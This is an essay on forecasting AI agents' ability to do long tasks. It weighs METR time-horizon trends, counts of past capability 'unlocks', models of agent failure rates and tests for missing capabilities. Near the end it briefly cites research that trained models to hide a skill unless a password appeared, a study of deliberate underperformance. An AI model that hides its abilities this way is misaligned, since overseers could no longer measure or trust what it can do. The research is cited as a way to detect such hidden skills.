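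Some of the rise since March may come from a change in which tasks researchers gave agents, as OpenAI warned. If agents did equal numbers of the monitoring and code-writing tasks above, they would succeed 52% of the time. If researchers gave them three monitoring tasks for every code-writing task, they would succeed about 66% of the time, even if the model hadn't improved. But researchers who trust agents more may also give them harder work, in which case the figures understate the improvement.

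Naam compares these results with benchmark trends. He estimates that agents succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. The trends would suggest roughly nine hours and six hours, which are 33 and 41 times as long. The 16-minute figure already includes an upward adjustment for faulty tools and for researchers who set unclear or impossible tasks.

The curve from METR's horizons gives a rough check. If we place OpenAI's two October figures at 2.8 and 5.7 hours, the middles of their ranges on a doubling scale, the curve reaches 50% at about 2.2 hours and 80% at about 16 minutes. The close agreement with Naam is partly luck, because we can't infer much from two points about tasks far shorter than either. Even so, 2.2 hours is far shorter than the working week on METR's new tasks.

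The gap could have several causes. METR times people who are generally skilled, but a specialist who knows the company's code may be up to ten times faster, so the same job counts as a longer task on METR's scale. Benchmarks also favour tasks with a clear right answer. Naam thinks this makes them badly misleading about real work, and that the gap is growing. He may be right about the gap, but the data from inside OpenAI cover only a few months, and both the tasks and the models were changing during that time.

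An agent with a low success rate can still be useful. Suppose a researcher gives an agent a three-hour task, it succeeds 46% of the time, and checking the result takes 20 minutes. The researcher saves 0.46 × 180 − 20 ≈ 63 minutes on average, even if failed attempts are worthless. The saving disappears if checking takes 83 minutes, which it can when work that looks finished needs substantial correction.

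Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas* (2026) reports that 27 of 28 OpenAI researchers said they would rather work with the newest internal model than with a mid-career engineer and a model from 2024. That is close to Karpathy's test of whether people would rather give work to an agent than to an employee. But the poll was small and its respondents build agents for a living, and some of their colleagues complained that agents lacked research taste and produced "AI slop".

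Two studies from autumn 2025 tested AI on work outside AI companies and reached very different results. OpenAI's GDPval gave models well-specified tasks from 44 occupations, and professionals judged the best model's output as good as or better than an expert's in about 48% of cases. The Remote Labor Index, from Scale AI and the Center for AI Safety, used 240 complete freelance projects in fields such as animation, architecture and game design. The best agent produced work a client would accept on 2.5% of the projects. Both studies predate the strongest current models, so their scores are out of date. The difference between their results fits Erdil's point to Patel that a job is more than a collection of separate tasks.

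METR studied how agents affect Anthropic's overall progress. It estimated that the company's internal capability index rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, and judged that AI-assisted research probably accounted for most of the acceleration. Naam notes that the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano think higher spending and other inputs explain much of it. Anthropic insisted that METR black out the most important parts of its published evidence, so outsiders can't settle the disagreement.

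### Has agency arrived?

Agents' ability to do long tasks has mostly arrived for software and other computer work that is easy to check. They now finish jobs that would take a person many hours, which they couldn't do when Erdil and Patel spoke. Karpathy himself wrote in January 2026 that within weeks he had gone from writing about 80% of his code by hand to leaving about 80% of it to agents.

There is still no agent that someone could hire as a remote worker. Agents fail too often without help, have poor judgment on open-ended work and do not learn a job as an employee would. Patel (2025) wrote in *Dwarkesh Patel's thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* that models were becoming more impressive as fast as people with short timelines predicted, but more useful only as fast as people with long timelines predicted. If he had seen Gemini 3 in 2020, he wrote, he would have been certain it could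 automate half of knowledge work. He concluded that his old idea of what that work required had been too narrow.

Patel admits that this is moving the goalposts, but he can point to AI revenue, which was still thousands of times smaller than what the world pays knowledge workers.

Whether agents came sooner than people predicted depends on the measure. By March 2026 Cotra thought her January forecast for software time horizons was clearly too cautious. In August she judged that milestones in general were arriving 30% to 50% faster than she had expected, with mathematics furthest ahead and logistics about on schedule. Her forecasts for 2025 had been somewhat too high on benchmark scores and much too low on revenue, which Erdil also underestimated.

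Other forecasts predicted that agents would arrive much sooner. *AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, described agents completing months-long software tasks by late 2026. Naam calculates that these tasks are more than 100 times as long as the ones agents handle reliably at OpenAI and Google.

The short-term record gives little evidence about who is right in the long run. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that forecasters surveyed about 2025 were, as a group, about right on benchmark scores. Those who expected human-level AI by 2030 did no better or worse than those who expected it later.

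Besiroglu's window for looking back starts in April 2028, but the recipe for today's agents already sounds simple. Developers take a language model, let it use tools in a loop and reward it for finishing tasks in thousands of practice environments. In 2025, Douglas thought computer use was the same kind of problem as software engineering but harder to fit into a feedback loop. Work published since then suggests that progress came from more of the same method rather than a new idea, which supports Patel's original suspicion. But leading developers say little about how they train their best models, and they may have needed tricks that outsiders don't know about.

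The recipe takes a lot of work to carry out. Patel describes a supply chain of companies that build environments to teach AI models tasks such as using a browser or making a financial model in Excel. He quotes the AI researcher Beren Millidge, who compares this to the expert systems of earlier decades, when developers paid specialists to turn their knowledge into rules. Developers now spend billions of dollars on questions and worked answers from specialists.

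Patel sees a contradiction in expecting human-like AI soon while spending so much on training models in specific skills. If models will soon learn on the job, they won't need these skills rehearsed in advance, and if they won't learn that way soon, human-like AI isn't close. He accepts that it's more efficient to teach a common tool, such as a browser or terminal, once than to have every copy of a model learn it separately. But he thinks most jobs depend on knowledge particular to one workplace. His example is a biologist who has to decide whether a dot on a slide is a macrophage, a kind of immune cell. An AI researcher told her that a model could easily learn this. Patel answers that it wouldn't be worth building a training pipeline for one laboratory's slides and then another for its next small task.

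He expected some developer to release an early form of learning on the job in 2026, and human-level learning to take another five to ten years. If it does come, people may well decide that it made capable agents possible and that all the hand-built environments were unnecessary.

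## How should a forecast of AI agents allow for hindsight?

A forecast of when agents will be able to do a job should count only the work still to be done, starting from the stack that exists today. Besiroglu's point about hindsight therefore lengthens the forecast only if parts of the stack for agents are still missing.

Suppose teams take 1.5 years on average to find the last step once all the parts exist, and developing a missing part would add five years. A forecaster who is 80% sure that nothing is missing should expect to wait 0.8 × 1.5 + 0.2 × 6.5 = 2.5 years. One who is only 30% sure should expect to wait five years. Neither estimate depends on what it took to build the existing parts.

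The past is still a useful warning, because people who thought they had all the parts have often overlooked some, as Papert did with computer vision in 1966. A forecaster who takes this seriously might lower her confidence from 80% to 60%, which adds a year to her estimate, but she has no reason to add the decades it took to develop the chips and the language models.

Both sides can misuse the argument. People who expect agents soon can point to the small last steps behind chat and reasoning and conclude that the next one is close, although a list of successes doesn't show that. People who expect agents late can answer every sign of progress by saying that nobody can see the hard part yet. They could say this whether a capability was one month or 30 years away, so it isn't evidence for either. To support a late date, they would have to name a missing part or give a reason to think there is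 one.

### Counting unlocks

Besiroglu and Erdil used the pace of past advances to estimate how much is missing. Besiroglu told Patel that AI had gained perhaps three broad capabilities, or "unlocks", over the past ten years. The first was playing complex games such as Go and Dota, the second was sophisticated language, and the third was abstract reasoning, together with coding and perhaps mathematics. That is about one unlock every three years. Developers increased training compute by nine or ten orders of magnitude (factors of ten) over the same period, so there was also about one unlock for every three orders of magnitude.

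He then asked how many more unlocks an AI system would need to match people at remote work. His candidates were coherence over very long tasks, agency, and the ability to understand images, sound and video as fully as a person does. He estimated that compute could grow by three or four more orders of magnitude before data centres, power plants and chip factories took up a sizeable share of world output.

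If three unlocks remain, the calendar version predicts they will take about nine years. The compute version is much more pessimistic, because three unlocks would need nine more orders of magnitude of compute, and only three or four may remain available.

In Erdil and Barnett, *Disagreements on AGI timelines*, Barnett used the same kind of count to argue for shorter timelines. If only three or four domains were left, he said, AI might be 10 to 15 years from doing everything. Erdil replied that the last three had taken nine orders of magnitude and that nobody could keep up such growth after the end of the decade. Barnett called this a very good point, then suggested that agency alone might create a lot of value, even if no other domain followed.

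An average of one every three years doesn't mean that unlocks arrive on schedule. Suppose they arrive at random, at an average rate of r per year, and the wait for the next one doesn't depend on how long ago the last one came. The chance that at least n arrive within t years is then

P = 1 − e^(−rt) × [1 + rt + (rt)²/2! + … + (rt)^(n−1)/(n−1)!].

If one unlock arrives every three years on average, rt for five years is 5/3, and e^(−5/3) is about 0.189. If two unlocks remain, the chance that both arrive in that time is 1 − 0.189 × (1 + 1.667), or about 50%. The last column below repeats the calculation with compute in place of years, assuming compute grows by 3.5 more orders of magnitude.

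| Unlocks still needed | All within 5 years | All within 10 years | Time until the odds are even | All within 3.5 orders of magnitude |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 81% | 96% | 2.1 years | 69% |
| 2 | 50% | 85% | 5.0 years | 33% |
| 3 | 23% | 65% | 8.0 years | 11% |
| 4 | 9% | 43% | 11.0 years | 3% |

The dispute over dates is mainly about how many breakthroughs are still needed. Two people who agree about the pace of AI progress can still give forecasts of 81% and 23% because one thinks a single breakthrough remains and the other thinks three do.

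### What counts as one unlock?

Besiroglu grouped the past unlocks after they had happened. By 2025 he could see that similar methods had worked for mathematics and code, so he counted them together. A forecaster in 2015 might well have listed translation, answering questions, programming and mathematics as four separate problems. Nobody knows yet which of Besiroglu's future unlocks a single method will solve together. Agency and long coherence could be one unlock, or agency could split into several. If all three of his future unlocks combined are only as big as one of his past ones, the five-year chance is 81% rather than 23%.

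The estimate also depends on the period chosen. Besiroglu spoke of ten years, but he also counted the nine or ten orders of magnitude from AlexNet, which was twelve and a half years before the interview. Three unlocks in that time is one every 4.2 years, which lowers the five-year chance of getting two more from 50% to 34%. Counting image recognition, AlexNet's own achievement, as a fourth unlock would bring the rate back to about one every three years.

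Three events are too few to estimate a rate precisely. If three unlocks arrive in ten years, a standard 95% interval for the underlying rate runs from one every 14 months to one every 16 years.

Erdil told Barnett he thought more unlocks were probably hidden. AI's effect on the economy had so far been small, he said, and the more closely people looked at intelligence, the more separate skills they found in it. They tended to notice that a skill was missing only once AI systems were good enough at everything else for it to matter. For example, models had become much better at common-sense questions about what happens to an object when somebody moves the one beneath it, but this had not transformed the economy. He added that someone in 2010 could also have said that only one or two things were left to figure out.

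To include Erdil's point about hidden unlocks in the calculation, we can assume that one unlock is known to be missing, and that each time developers supply one, there is an even chance they will find they need another. The average wait then doubles from three years to six, and the chance of finishing within five years falls from 81% to 1 − e^(−5/6), or about 57%. Barnett explained the small economic effect differently. Workers need many skills at once, so each unlock may add little value until developers have supplied them all. Erdil agreed that one couldn't simply extrapolate from the past impact. This weakens his own evidence for hidden unlocks but doesn't affect his remark about 2010.

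The calculation also assumes that unlocks come one after another, though developers can work on several at once. If each of three missing unlocks took three years on average, independently of the others, the chance of getting all three within five years would be 0.81³, or 53%. But people also worked on several at once in the past. OpenAI tried to build agents in 2016, while other researchers worked on games and language. If six problems were open in 2015 and researchers solved three of them in ten years, each problem had about an even chance of being solved in a decade. At that rate, the chance of solving the other three within five years is only about 2.5%.

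Neither version is quite right, because the problems depend on one another. Progress on agents depended on language models, so the yearly chance of a breakthrough in agency must be much higher now than in 2016. A single average rate leaves out this change, which is probably the best argument against relying on the count.

Erdil expected one more unlock on the scale of mathematics before 2030. He guessed that it would not be agency, and thought long context and multimodal understanding were more likely. Agents have since improved a good deal on software and other checkable work, so the guess looks doubtful. But he and Besiroglu never said what would count as unlocking agency, so nobody can say whether one fewer unlock remains.

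### Extending a trend

A forecaster can avoid counting by extending a measured trend. The usual choice is METR's time horizon, which doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025. In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) worked out how that trend would change if compute grew more slowly.

In their model, the time horizon depends on training compute multiplied by the quality of the algorithms, and algorithms improve as researchers spend more compute on experiments. Since horizons and compute both grew at steady rates, the model implies that

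future horizon growth = past horizon growth × (future compute growth / past compute growth).

If compute growth halves, the length of task that agents can complete doubles every 14 months instead of every seven. Whitfill and his co-authors applied this to OpenAI's spending projections, in which growth slows from about 2028. They project that agents will complete month-long tasks with 50% success in 2033 instead of 2029. The delay for 80% success is seven years, because that milestone comes later anyway and more of the wait falls in the slow period.

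They checked part of the model on two families of language models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, whose members differ in compute but hardly in method. On a logarithmic scale, the horizon rose with compute in a roughly straight line, levelling off somewhat at the top. A bigger assumption is that researchers, human or artificial, can't make up for scarce compute by thinking harder. The model therefore rules out from the start that AI systems could rapidly improve their own software.

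Progress has also outpaced the starting trend. According to second-hand reports of METR's latest results, agents can now finish some tasks that take a person a working week. If so, they need only about two more doublings to reach tasks that take a month. At one doubling every four months, that would happen in mid-2027. Both 2029 and 2033 look late by comparison, though measurements of such long tasks are very uncertain.

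Erdil (2025), in *What AI can currently do is not the story*, accepts extrapolating from trends for tasks that AI can already do at some minimal level, but thinks this misleads people about tasks that AI can't do at all. Scores on such a task stay near zero, and a straight line through them may not reach 100% for decades or centuries. His best example is a table of what AI could and couldn't do, from a 2016 article by the AI researcher Andrew Ng. The table didn't include programming, mathematics, image generation or question answering, which all seemed important by 2025.

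Erdil makes the same complaint about the economist Daron Acemoglu, who estimated in 2024 that AI would raise output by about 0.7% over ten years. Acemoglu began with the 20% of tasks that language models might affect, kept the 23% of those that would be worth automating, and assumed savings of about 15% on the remaining tasks. Erdil calls this a reasonable estimate for better versions of existing language models, but not for whatever AI becomes in ten years.

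His objection is closely connected to the count of unlocks, because a measured trend starts only after an unlock and can't be used to predict when the next one will arrive.

For tasks that AI can't yet do, Erdil reasons from the human brain, which shows that the task is possible with limited resources. He lists four things that should be enough to build a neural network for any task a brain can do:

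- about 10^15 operations per second to run it
- about 10^24 operations to train it
- as much training data as a person sees in a lifetime
- a learning algorithm as good as the brain's, small enough to fit in the genome, which evolution found with less than 10^45 operations

He thought developers in 2025 already had the first three for most tasks but lacked the algorithm. To estimate when they might find it, he assumed that the search would take more than the 10^26 to 10^30 operations already used but no more than evolution's 10^45, with every order of magnitude equally likely. If the total number of operations used grows a thousandfold by 2030, it crosses three of the 15 orders of magnitude between 10^30 and 10^45, which gives a 20% chance of finding the algorithm by then. He halved this to 10% because the model might be wrong, then argued that the true figure should be well above 10% because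 developers can make up for a worse algorithm with more compute.

The answer depends heavily on the upper limit, which Erdil took from physics because there was no better way to narrow it down. If the search needed at most 10^36 operations, the same reasoning would give 50%. His list also puts everything unknown into one item, so a forecaster can learn from it that something is missing, but not whether agents need it for a task such as filing a tax return.

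Seven weeks later, Erdil used a trend himself in *The case for multi-decade AI timelines* (Erdil, 2025). No benchmark measures the automation of remote work, so he asked which trend someone with a short timeline is extending. He settled on the revenue of Nvidia, which sells most of the chips for AI, and asked when that revenue would reach $20 trillion a year, his estimate of what the world pays for work that people could do remotely.

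Assuming constant percentage growth gave a forecast of seven or eight years. Since early 2023, though, Nvidia's annualized revenue had risen by a roughly constant $20 billion each quarter, and extrapolating that trend gave centuries. Erdil made an assumption between the two, that the growth rate falls by about 30% with each doubling, and got around 20 years. He put the chance of full automation within ten years at 30%.

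So far Nvidia's revenue has stayed closer to his fast path. Its quarterly revenue doubled in a year to $96 billion, as Fortune reported in August 2026 in *Nvidia doubled its quarterly revenue to $96 billion and crushes estimates*. That is an annual rate of about $385 billion. If the annual rate had instead risen by $20 billion each quarter from its early 2025 level of about $157 billion, it would have reached only $277 billion. Erdil could fairly answer that 18 months is too short to prove much, since the revenue of internet companies doubled every year through the 1990s and then growth slowed tenfold.

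### Are long tasks chains of short ones?

Extending the horizon trend is safest if a long task is a chain of short ones. Agents would then need only to become more reliable at steps they can already do. If long tasks require something else, part of the stack may be missing, and the trend could stall where that part starts to matter. Patel leaned towards the first view when he said computer work consists of tasks like booking a flight. Erdil told him this was like saying that everything people do is just moving parts of the body.

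The mathematics of a chain is simple. If each step succeeds with probability p, and a single failure ruins the task, then an agent with an overall success rate of s can manage

H = ln(s) / ln(p)

steps. At 99% accuracy per step, an agent completes a task of 69 steps half the time. At 99.9% it can manage 693. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) makes this point to explain why gains that look tiny on short tests can greatly extend what an agent can finish. It also reports that real models don't fit the formula exactly, because their accuracy changes during a task and they sometimes correct their own mistakes.

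Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, applied the idea to METR's data by proposing that an agent has a constant chance of failing in each minute that the task would take a person. An agent with a 50% chance of completing a task would then have a 25% chance of completing one twice as long. The 80% horizon, the task length at which the agent succeeds 80% of the time, should be 0.32 times the 50% horizon. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, METR measured an 80% horizon of about 15 minutes and a 50% horizon of about 59 minutes. The ratio is 0.25, which is within the margin of error of Ord's prediction.

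People did better on long tasks than a constant failure rate would predict. About half of them succeeded at tasks of an hour and a half. At a constant failure rate, almost nobody would have finished a 12-hour task, but more than 20% did. Ord suggested that people might be better at repairing earlier mistakes.

In February 2026 he changed his mind about agents. Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, describes another researcher's analysis that used a slightly more flexible curve. If h is the 50% horizon, the chance of completing a task of length t on this curve is

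S(t) = 0.5^((t/h)^k).

When k is 1 the failure rate is constant, and when k is below 1 the rate falls as the task goes on. Every agent in METR's data had a k below 1, typically about 0.6, compared with about 0.37 for people.

For an agent with a 50% horizon of 16 hours, a constant rate gives a 0.1% chance of finishing a 160-hour task, while a k of 0.6 gives 6%. But the lower k also means the agent is less reliable on short tasks, and the longest task it finishes 99% of the time shrinks from 14 minutes to about 50 seconds. METR's curve fits the data slightly better and gives a 99% horizon 20 times as long as the new curve's, so Ord considers these horizons deeply uncertain.

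A falling curve can also mislead when it averages over easy and hard tasks. Suppose half of all tasks are easy for an agent, with a half-life of 64 hours, and half are hard, with a half-life of one hour. Within each task, the failure rate is constant. Averaged over both kinds, the agent completes 74% of one-hour tasks. Someone who assumed one constant rate for all tasks would then expect it to complete 9% of eight-hour tasks, but it completes 46%, nearly all of them easy. The agent seems to get more reliable as it works only because most of the hard tasks fail early, leaving mainly easy ones.

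Ord mentioned this possibility in a footnote in 2025. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that the problem is general. A curve like METR's can fit agents whose failure rate rises during a task, however precisely METR measures it, and usually fits constant and falling rates too. Zhao's remedy is to run the same tasks repeatedly. If the failure rate is constant, succeeding at two one-hour tasks should be as likely as succeeding at one two-hour task. Two short successes should be less likely than one long one if the rate falls during a task, and more likely if it rises.

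Zhao could try this because METR has published results for individual runs. No model's results clearly supported a falling rate. For five leading models in METR's older data, the results counted against both a constant and a falling rate, but in the newer data the outcome depended on how METR had obtained the human times. Zhao's test assumes that separate runs are independent and that long tasks are no harder per minute than short ones. The rate could also appear to rise because human time is a poor measure of difficulty.

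A better experiment would take one task and make it longer. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (2026) reports something close to this. On tasks in which a model directs a body's actions, the success rate of GPT-5 variants fell from 93% to 41%, 26% and then 7% as the tasks grew longer. Claude 4's fell from 96% to 4%. These models date from 2025. With three runs at each length, the results are too noisy to show whether success fell faster than it would if every step were equally hard.

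Task length may not be the main difficulty anyway. Erdil told Barnett about a short puzzle in which a model has to find a password in one of 16 numbered files at the lowest cost. If a file is empty, all the files with lower numbers are empty too, so the password must be in the last file. Reasoning models of early 2025 opened files at random until they found it. Such a model would also fail at long tasks, but the ability to work for longer wouldn't help it.

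The way companies work gives some support to the chain view. They divide a year-long project among people who each handle a part for a few days or weeks, and agents could do the same. But somebody still has to divide the project and notice when the parts no longer fit together. If agents can do that too, the horizon trend could continue for a long time without another unlock. If they can't, coherence over long tasks belongs on Besiroglu's list as a separate item.

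### Testing a stack before the outcome is known

All these methods depend on knowing what is missing, and there are ways to investigate that before anyone has succeeded.

One way to allow for hindsight is to try a promising recipe on models of different strengths. If it doesn't help weak models, helps middling ones a little and helps the best ones more, the missing part is probably a better base model, and forecasters have some idea of when to expect one. They can learn much less from a single failure. When RL failed on DeepSeek's small models, the company's researchers couldn't yet have known whether the problem was the recipe or the models.

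Forecasters can also train a model briefly on the task itself. In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (2024), Charlie Snell and colleagues studied abilities that seem to appear suddenly once language models reach a certain size. They found that extra training on examples of a task made the ability appear in weaker models than it otherwise would, and that more examples made it appear in weaker models still. In some cases, they could use this pattern to predict whether models trained with up to four times as much compute would have the ability without the extra training.

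Growth of nine orders of magnitude since AlexNet is about fivefold a year, so a factor of four gives only about ten months' warning. The tests also used short questions with known answers, such as school mathematics, rather than jobs that last for weeks. But the method does check for an ability that ordinary testing would miss. In related work in 2024, Ryan Greenblatt, Fabien Roger and colleagues trained models to hide a skill unless the prompt contained a password, and found that a few good examples were often enough to bring the skill back. Later researchers have used pass@k in a similar way, to check whether a model already produces some correct answers for RL to reinforce.

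A forecaster can also list the parts that AI agents still seem to be missing and write down a test for each, which forces her to apply the same standard before and after a breakthrough. Each test should be specific, like Besiroglu's example of finishing a new Steam game without a guide, because "agency" is too vague to test. She should also leave some probability for missing parts that nobody has thought of.

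The last remedy is to put forecasts in writing. Warnings do little to reduce hindsight bias, but a dated record makes it harder for forecasters to misremember what they thought. Memory is unreliable even for public statements. In April 2025, Patel, Besiroglu and Erdil were unsure whether Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had said AGI was two or three years away when Patel interviewed him two years earlier.

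The written debate *AI Timelines*, from November 2023, leaves less room for doubt. Kokotajlo, Cotra and Erdil each gave a median estimate of when AI would be able to do 99% of the jobs that were then fully remote. Kokotajlo said 4 years (late 2027), Cotra 13 (2036) and Erdil 40 (2063). Kokotajlo's date is a year away, and neither he nor his critics can now change the question they answered.

A written forecast also fixes in advance how much the outcome should change the forecaster's mind. Suppose she thinks it equally likely that one unlock remains and that three do. At Besiroglu's rate, the chance of full remote work within five years is 81% if one remains and 23% if three do. If full remote work arrives in time, her confidence that only one unlock remained should rise from 50% to 78%. If it doesn't, her confidence should fall to 20%. Having written this down, she can't decide afterwards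 that the result was obvious or that it proves nothing.

Failed attempts belong in the same record, along with the method, base model and effort behind each. A team that gives up on an idea in 2026 may have had a good idea that its base model couldn't yet make work, and without a record, other teams may not know to try it again in 2028.

### Learning on the job

Agents still don't learn on the job as an employee does. Patel's standard is knowing a firm as well as an employee does after six months. A forecaster could split that standard into parts and test each one.

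| Part that may be missing | A possible test |
|---|---|
| Room for months of experience | Give the model the complete record of a job as input, and see whether its work improves as much as an employee's would |
| Judgment about what to keep | Compare an agent that uses its own notes with one that uses notes by an experienced employee |
| A way to change the model without damaging it | Train the model on a month of work, then test it again on everything it could do before |
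| Learning from ordinary feedback | Tell the agent only what a new employee would hear, and count how often it repeats a mistake |
| Something else | See whether an agent that passes the other tests still learns more slowly than a new employee |

The first part looks close. An employee who reads, hears and writes 10,000 words a day handles about 1.25 million words in six months, or about 1.7 million tokens. That is 13 times what DeepSeek's V3.2 can take in, but Google already offered models that accept a million tokens in 2024. Screen recordings would take far more tokens than text. Accepting a long record is easier than using it well, so the test has to measure the agent's work, not the size of its input.

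The third part has been a known problem since at least 1989, when Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen described how a neural network that learns new material can abruptly lose what it learned before. Developers prevent much of this loss by mixing old material in with the new, which is manageable when they train one model for everybody but harder when they have to do it separately for every firm and every week.

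Trying the recipe on weaker models would work well here. A developer could give the same note-taking software to its models from 2024, 2025 and 2026, have each do ten weeks of a simulated job, and compare each model's performance in the last week with its first. If the newer models improve much more, better base models are supplying what was missing, and a forecaster can extend that trend. If the models start at different levels but none improves, something else is missing. We would learn less from extra training on examples, because hardly anyone has recorded people learning a job over months.

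Counting unlocks gives a rough check on Patel's date. In June 2025 he put even odds on human-like learning by 2032, about seven years away. At Besiroglu's rate, a single missing unlock has even odds of arriving within 2.1 years, two within five years and three within eight. Patel was in effect treating learning on the job as two or three unlocks the size of reasoning. That may be right, and the table of tests suggests a way to check. If agents soon pass the tests for notes and feedback without any change to the model, his date is probably too late. If they pass only the first test by the end of 2027, at least one large part is probably still missing.

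Developers have probably tried several of these methods already. Outsiders can't tell whether developers have made two serious attempts or twenty, and the number matters a lot for a forecast.
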